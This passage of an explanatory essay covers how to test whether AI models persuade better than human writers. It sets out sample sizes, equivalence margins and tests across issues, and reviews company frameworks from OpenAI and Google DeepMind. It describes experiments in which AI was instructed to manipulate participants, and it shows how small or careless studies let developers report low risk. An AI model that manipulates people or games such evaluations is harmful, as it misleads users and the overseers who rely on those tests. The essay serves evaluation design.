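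A margin of 0.1 standard deviations can be large relative to the effects being compared. If opinions on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 points (an invented figure), the margin would be 2.5 points, about three quarters of the human messages' effect on opinions about the smoking ban. Hölbling and colleagues tested only whether the average differed from zero, so readers have to choose a margin after seeing the interval.

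### Who should have to prove what?

A scientist who claims that AI is more persuasive than humans has to show that the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. This is reasonable because chance can easily produce a false lead, and a striking result is likely to attract attention.

However, a developer that only has to report that its model was "not significantly more persuasive" benefits from running a small study. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI truly leads by 2 points on an issue, that 100 people read each source, and that their answers have a standard deviation of 15 points after accounting for their starting opinions. The lead would be significant in only about 15% of such studies, and in the rest the developer could truthfully report no significant advantage.

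A developer that claims low risk should therefore have to show that the upper bound of the interval is below δ. With 100 readers per source, the interval extends about 4.2 points on either side of the estimate, so even a model exactly as persuasive as humans would pass a 2-point threshold only 15% of the time. This rule would give the developer a good reason to recruit more readers.

Careless experiments also make AI look safer. If participants skim the texts, both the AI and the human articles persuade them less, and the difference shrinks towards zero. This makes it harder to show that the AI is more persuasive and easier to show that the two are equivalent. To rule out this explanation for a tie, the developer needs a control group and evidence that the human texts persuaded readers about as much as such texts usually do.

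A serious objection to making developers prove low risk is that many harmless models would fail. Suppose a model exactly ties with humans on twelve issues, and the study has enough readers to give each issue an 80% chance of an upper bound below δ. If the results are independent, all twelve issues will pass in only 7% of studies. The developer would also have a strong incentive to argue for a generous margin.

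The right threshold depends largely on what happens to a model when the evidence is inconclusive. Blocking a release because one confidence interval was inconclusive by chance would be excessive. Asking for more data, or restricting the model's use in political campaigning in the meantime, is much less restrictive and seems reasonable given the uncertainty. Someone other than the developer should approve the margin.

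### What if the threshold is a number of wins?

If the model counts as more persuasive when it beats humans on at least three issues, three nominal wins don't prove that it meets that threshold. The three wins in the invented table are good evidence that the model has a real lead on at least one issue, but the other two could be luck.

Benjamini and Heller (2008), in *Screening for Partial Conjunction Hypotheses*, developed a test for claims that an effect is real in at least u out of n cases. To test whether the AI truly leads in at least three of twelve instances, we start by supposing that it leads in at most two. In the worst case, those two have the smallest p-values, so we set them aside. The AI would then have no real lead in any of the other ten, and we can test that with a Bonferroni correction for ten tests. In general:

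p-value for "at least u of n" = (n − u + 1) × the u-th smallest p-value

| Claim about the invented table | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The AI truly leads in at least one instance | 12 × 0.0062 | 0.07 |
| The AI truly leads in at least two | 11 × 0.0122 | 0.13 |
| The AI truly leads in at least three | 10 × 0.0228 | 0.23 |

The three nominal wins would therefore not meet a rule requiring three real wins. This version of the test is still valid when instances share a human article, as OpenAI's probably did.

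The one-sided Gail–Simon test gave a p-value of 0.025 for the claim that the AI had at least one real lead. This test combines the evidence from all the AI's leads, while the Bonferroni version uses only the strongest. Only the Gail–Simon result passes the 5% level here, so researchers should choose the test in advance.

All these tests are for a lead greater than zero. To count only leads large enough to matter, researchers can instead test whether each difference exceeds a minimum margin, δ. With δ set at 2 points, the smallest p-value in the invented table rises from 0.0062 to 0.067, and the p-value for the claim that at least one lead exceeds 2 points is 0.80.

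A fixed number of wins also becomes easier to reach as researchers add issues. Three real leads would be a quarter of twelve issues but only 3% of a hundred, which might not worry anyone. A share of issues is a better threshold.

### What if the AI gets to use its best text?

Suppose an AI writes ten drafts on one issue that are, on average, exactly as persuasive as a human article. In this invented example, the drafts' true persuasiveness has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and 100 people read each draft, with the same reader variation of 15 points. The top-scoring draft will score about 3.3 points above the average of the ten, but only about 1.6 points of that lead will reflect greater persuasiveness, and the rest will be due to luck in which readers it got.

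Researchers should test the chosen draft again on new readers, as they should a winning prompt or issue. Detecting a lead of 1.6 points takes about 1,300 readers per source, but a researcher who believed the lead was 3.3 points would recruit only about 330.

The threshold also has to specify how many drafts the AI may write. With 100 drafts instead of ten, and still 100 readers for each, the best draft's true lead would be about 2.7 points. The same model would fall below a 2-point threshold with ten drafts but exceed it with 100. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a related point about capability tests in general, treating any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what users may later achieve.

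Propagandists can also commission several human articles and test them. The fairest comparison probably gives both sides the same budget, which would buy far fewer human drafts than AI drafts. The AI's advantage would then come partly from its lower cost, as it would in a real campaign.

### How many readers does it take?

The number of readers needed for each source on each issue is approximately

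n = 2σ² × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here, d is the lead researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of readers' answers after accounting for their starting opinions. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. With d = 2 and σ = 15, n is about 880.

Testing twelve issues separately would therefore take about 21,000 readings of AI and human texts. A Bonferroni correction raises z₁ to 2.87 and n to about 1,550, which brings the total to about 37,000 readings. If each participant reads about three issues, the study needs about a third as many participants as readings, plus a control group.

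Showing that a lead is small takes as large a sample as showing that it exists. If the AI truly ties on an issue, about 880 readers per source give an 80% chance that the upper bound on its lead will be below the 2-point threshold. If it truly leads by 1 point, the gap to the threshold is half as large, and the same chance requires about 3,500 readers per source. If the AI truly ties on all twelve issues, an 80% chance that every upper bound will be below 2 points requires about 1,840 readers per source on each issue.

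These numbers apply only to claims about the particular texts in the study. A claim about AI and human writers in general also requires enough texts. If texts vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as in the invented example, a study needs at least nine texts per source on an issue to have 80% power to detect a 2-point lead, however many readers it has. With 20 texts per source, about 1,580 readers are enough.

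The average costs much less to measure than the results on individual issues. If issues vary as much as in the invented table, a study with 20 issues and about 113 readers per source on each has roughly an 80% chance of showing that a truly tied AI is less than 2 points ahead. Such a study needs about 4,500 readings in total. A developer with a limited budget will therefore tend to report the average, even when the danger lies in particular issues.

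### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

Under the framework it adopted on 15 April 2025, OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria, which require a risk to be

- plausible, with a causal path from the AI to the harm
- measurable
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
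- "net new", meaning that the harm was not already possible without frontier AI at the same scale, for the same cost and by the same kind of actor
- immediate once it happens, or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI did not say which of these requirements persuasion failed to meet. Severity is an obvious candidate, since it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a set of articles. The last requirement is another, because opinions usually change gradually and opponents can respond.

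A comparison with human writers bears mainly on whether the harm is net new. A model that only matched professionals might meet that criterion, because it could produce equally persuasive writing at a previously impossible scale and price. But beating professionals in every instance would not by itself satisfy the other criteria. A test like the one on GPT-4o could no longer decide a model's risk rating. OpenAI also dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which it said had played no operational part in its work.

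In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a summary of the changes, OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and points to its work on standards for labelling where content comes from.

Some critics objected. Fortune quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, as saying that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the new version, calls dropping persuasion unacceptable. In discussing other risks, it also rejects defending only against threats that someone can describe in detail.

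Usage rules are a sensible way to deal with a risk that depends so much on distribution. But they do not replace a test, because a company can enforce them without measuring how persuasive its models are.

### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. A model reaches the level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this can reasonably be expected to cause severe additional harm. The company calls the level exploratory and gives no numerical threshold for "substantially".

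"Additional" harm means harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Human propagandists would still exist without it, so the appropriate baseline under this definition seems to be human persuasion. The definition also applies to particular contexts, so a weak result in one area doesn't offset a dangerous one in another.

Google DeepMind sets an *alert threshold* below the critical level to warn the company that a model may reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the critical level. If the model still seems far away, the company may revise the threshold. That could be reasonable if the original was too cautious, but outsiders can't judge the change because they have never seen the threshold.

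According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company treats a model as having reached a critical level unless it can rule that out. The report's harmful manipulation test shows how much this rule depends on the details of the test. Of 610 participants in the UK, 421 talked with an AI that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments.

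Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly better than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were not near the alert thresholds but did not give the thresholds' values.

The lack of a significant improvement over the older model is weak reassurance. If 421 people had talked with each model and 30% had changed their minds (an invented share), the new model's odds of success could be a third higher than the old one's without the difference being significant. Several successive increases of this size could add up to a large one that no single comparison detects. A fixed threshold avoids this problem if the company tests whether the upper bound of the confidence interval is below it.

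### A larger test with information cards

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a much larger study of Gemini 3 Pro, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments on public policy, personal finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example about a policy or which of two fictitious food supplements they preferred. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between two funds. About a third then turned over cards with one-sided information. The rest chatted for at least five turns with an AI that argued for one option without revealing its goal. The AI was instructed to manipulate in half of these conversations and not to deceive in the other half. Afterwards, everyone answered again and had chances to act on their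 opinion, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

The study had twelve sets of comparisons, covering four outcomes in each of three subject areas. At least one version of the AI significantly beat the cards in seven: three in public policy, three in finance and one in health. In health, the version without instructions to manipulate was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. An overall average would have hidden most of these differences between subject areas and outcomes.

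None of these results shows that the AI is more persuasive than a human, because no human persuader took part. A person who can answer questions and objections would presumably be harder to beat than a set of cards. Comparing the AI with cards errs on the side of caution in a safety test, because a weak baseline makes the AI look more dangerous.

The cards also varied in strength. Akbulut and colleagues found them unusually effective in health, where they were reviews by a focus group, and noted that this might partly explain the AI's poor results there. A developer could therefore lower its model's score by writing better cards.

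The researchers reported odds ratios but did not specify how large an effect would have to be to matter. Using an odds ratio as a threshold also requires care, because the same ratio can represent very different numbers of people. With an odds ratio of 2, the share of people who change their minds could rise from 2% to about 4%, or from 30% to about 46% (invented figures). The second increase represents about eight times as many people.

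Counting manipulative tactics would not make a good substitute threshold. On public policy, the AI used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and 8.8% when not, but the two versions were about equally successful. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, although the researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics.

A threshold may not transfer from one country to another either. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US. These comparisons combine all the experimental groups, including people who read cards, so they show that the populations respond differently, but not necessarily that the AI's advantage differs.

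King (2026) warns in Google DeepMind's announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that behaviour in the experiments does not necessarily predict behaviour outside them. The company released the materials for running the studies, so other researchers could add human persuaders.

### European rules and the newest model reports

According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. An AI that persuades better than any human does not break the Article 5 prohibition if it does no harm, but a mediocre persuader could break it by targeting vulnerable people.

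Researchers can't test such a limit directly, because inflicting significant harm on participants would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues instead used small stakes, such as a £3 bonus, and treated the results as a sign of possible larger harm. Someone still has to decide what change in such an experiment corresponds to significant harm outside it.

Other recent model reports also cover harmful manipulation. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about fifteen pages on it, up from about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. Its section on how well safeguards against misuse work covers only cyberattacks and weapons.

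Companies still make most of these judgements themselves. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework's current version, calls that version an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### A model preregistration

Samadi argues that the public needs to see the comparison, the threshold rule and the remaining uncertainty behind a safety claim. A developer could publish the plan below before testing whether a model writes more persuasive articles than professionals. All the numbers are invented.

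| Part of the plan | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Humans | 60 professional opinion writers, with a bonus for the most persuasive articles |
| Issues | Twelve, drawn at random from a list by an outside panel, each argued in one randomly chosen direction |
| Texts | 20 AI and 20 human articles per issue, with the same instructions and word limit |
| Readers | 1,600 per source on each issue, plus a control group |
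| Outcome | Agreement from 0 to 100, before and immediately after reading |
| Margin | 2 points, approved by the outside panel |
| Validity check | The human articles must move readers significantly further than the control text |
| Average | A 95% interval that treats issues, texts and readers as samples |
| Instances | Flag every issue on which the AI leads in a one-sided test at 5%, then retest it with new articles and new readers |
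| Confirmation | An issue counts as a win only if the AI leads significantly in the retest, after a Bonferroni correction for the number of issues retested |

If the validity check fails, the developer draws no conclusion and repeats the study. Otherwise, the result determines what it says and does.

| Result | Public claim | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound of the average above 2 | More persuasive than professionals by a margin that matters | Add safeguards for all persuasive writing before release |
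| Upper bound below 2, no confirmed wins | No average lead that matters, and no confirmed lead on any issue tested | Release with the usual safeguards |
| Upper bound below 2, at least one confirmed win | No average lead that matters, but more persuasive on the issues named | Add safeguards for those issues and similar ones |
| Interval includes 2 | Undecided | Add the same safeguards as for a clear lead, and test more issues |

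If the lead varies between issues with a standard deviation of 2 points, and articles vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval for the average lead would be about ±1.3 points. The first round would flag an issue with a true lead of 2 points about 88% of the time. If the AI's true lead were zero on all twelve issues, the first round would flag an average of 0.6 issues by chance, and the retest would remove nearly all of them.
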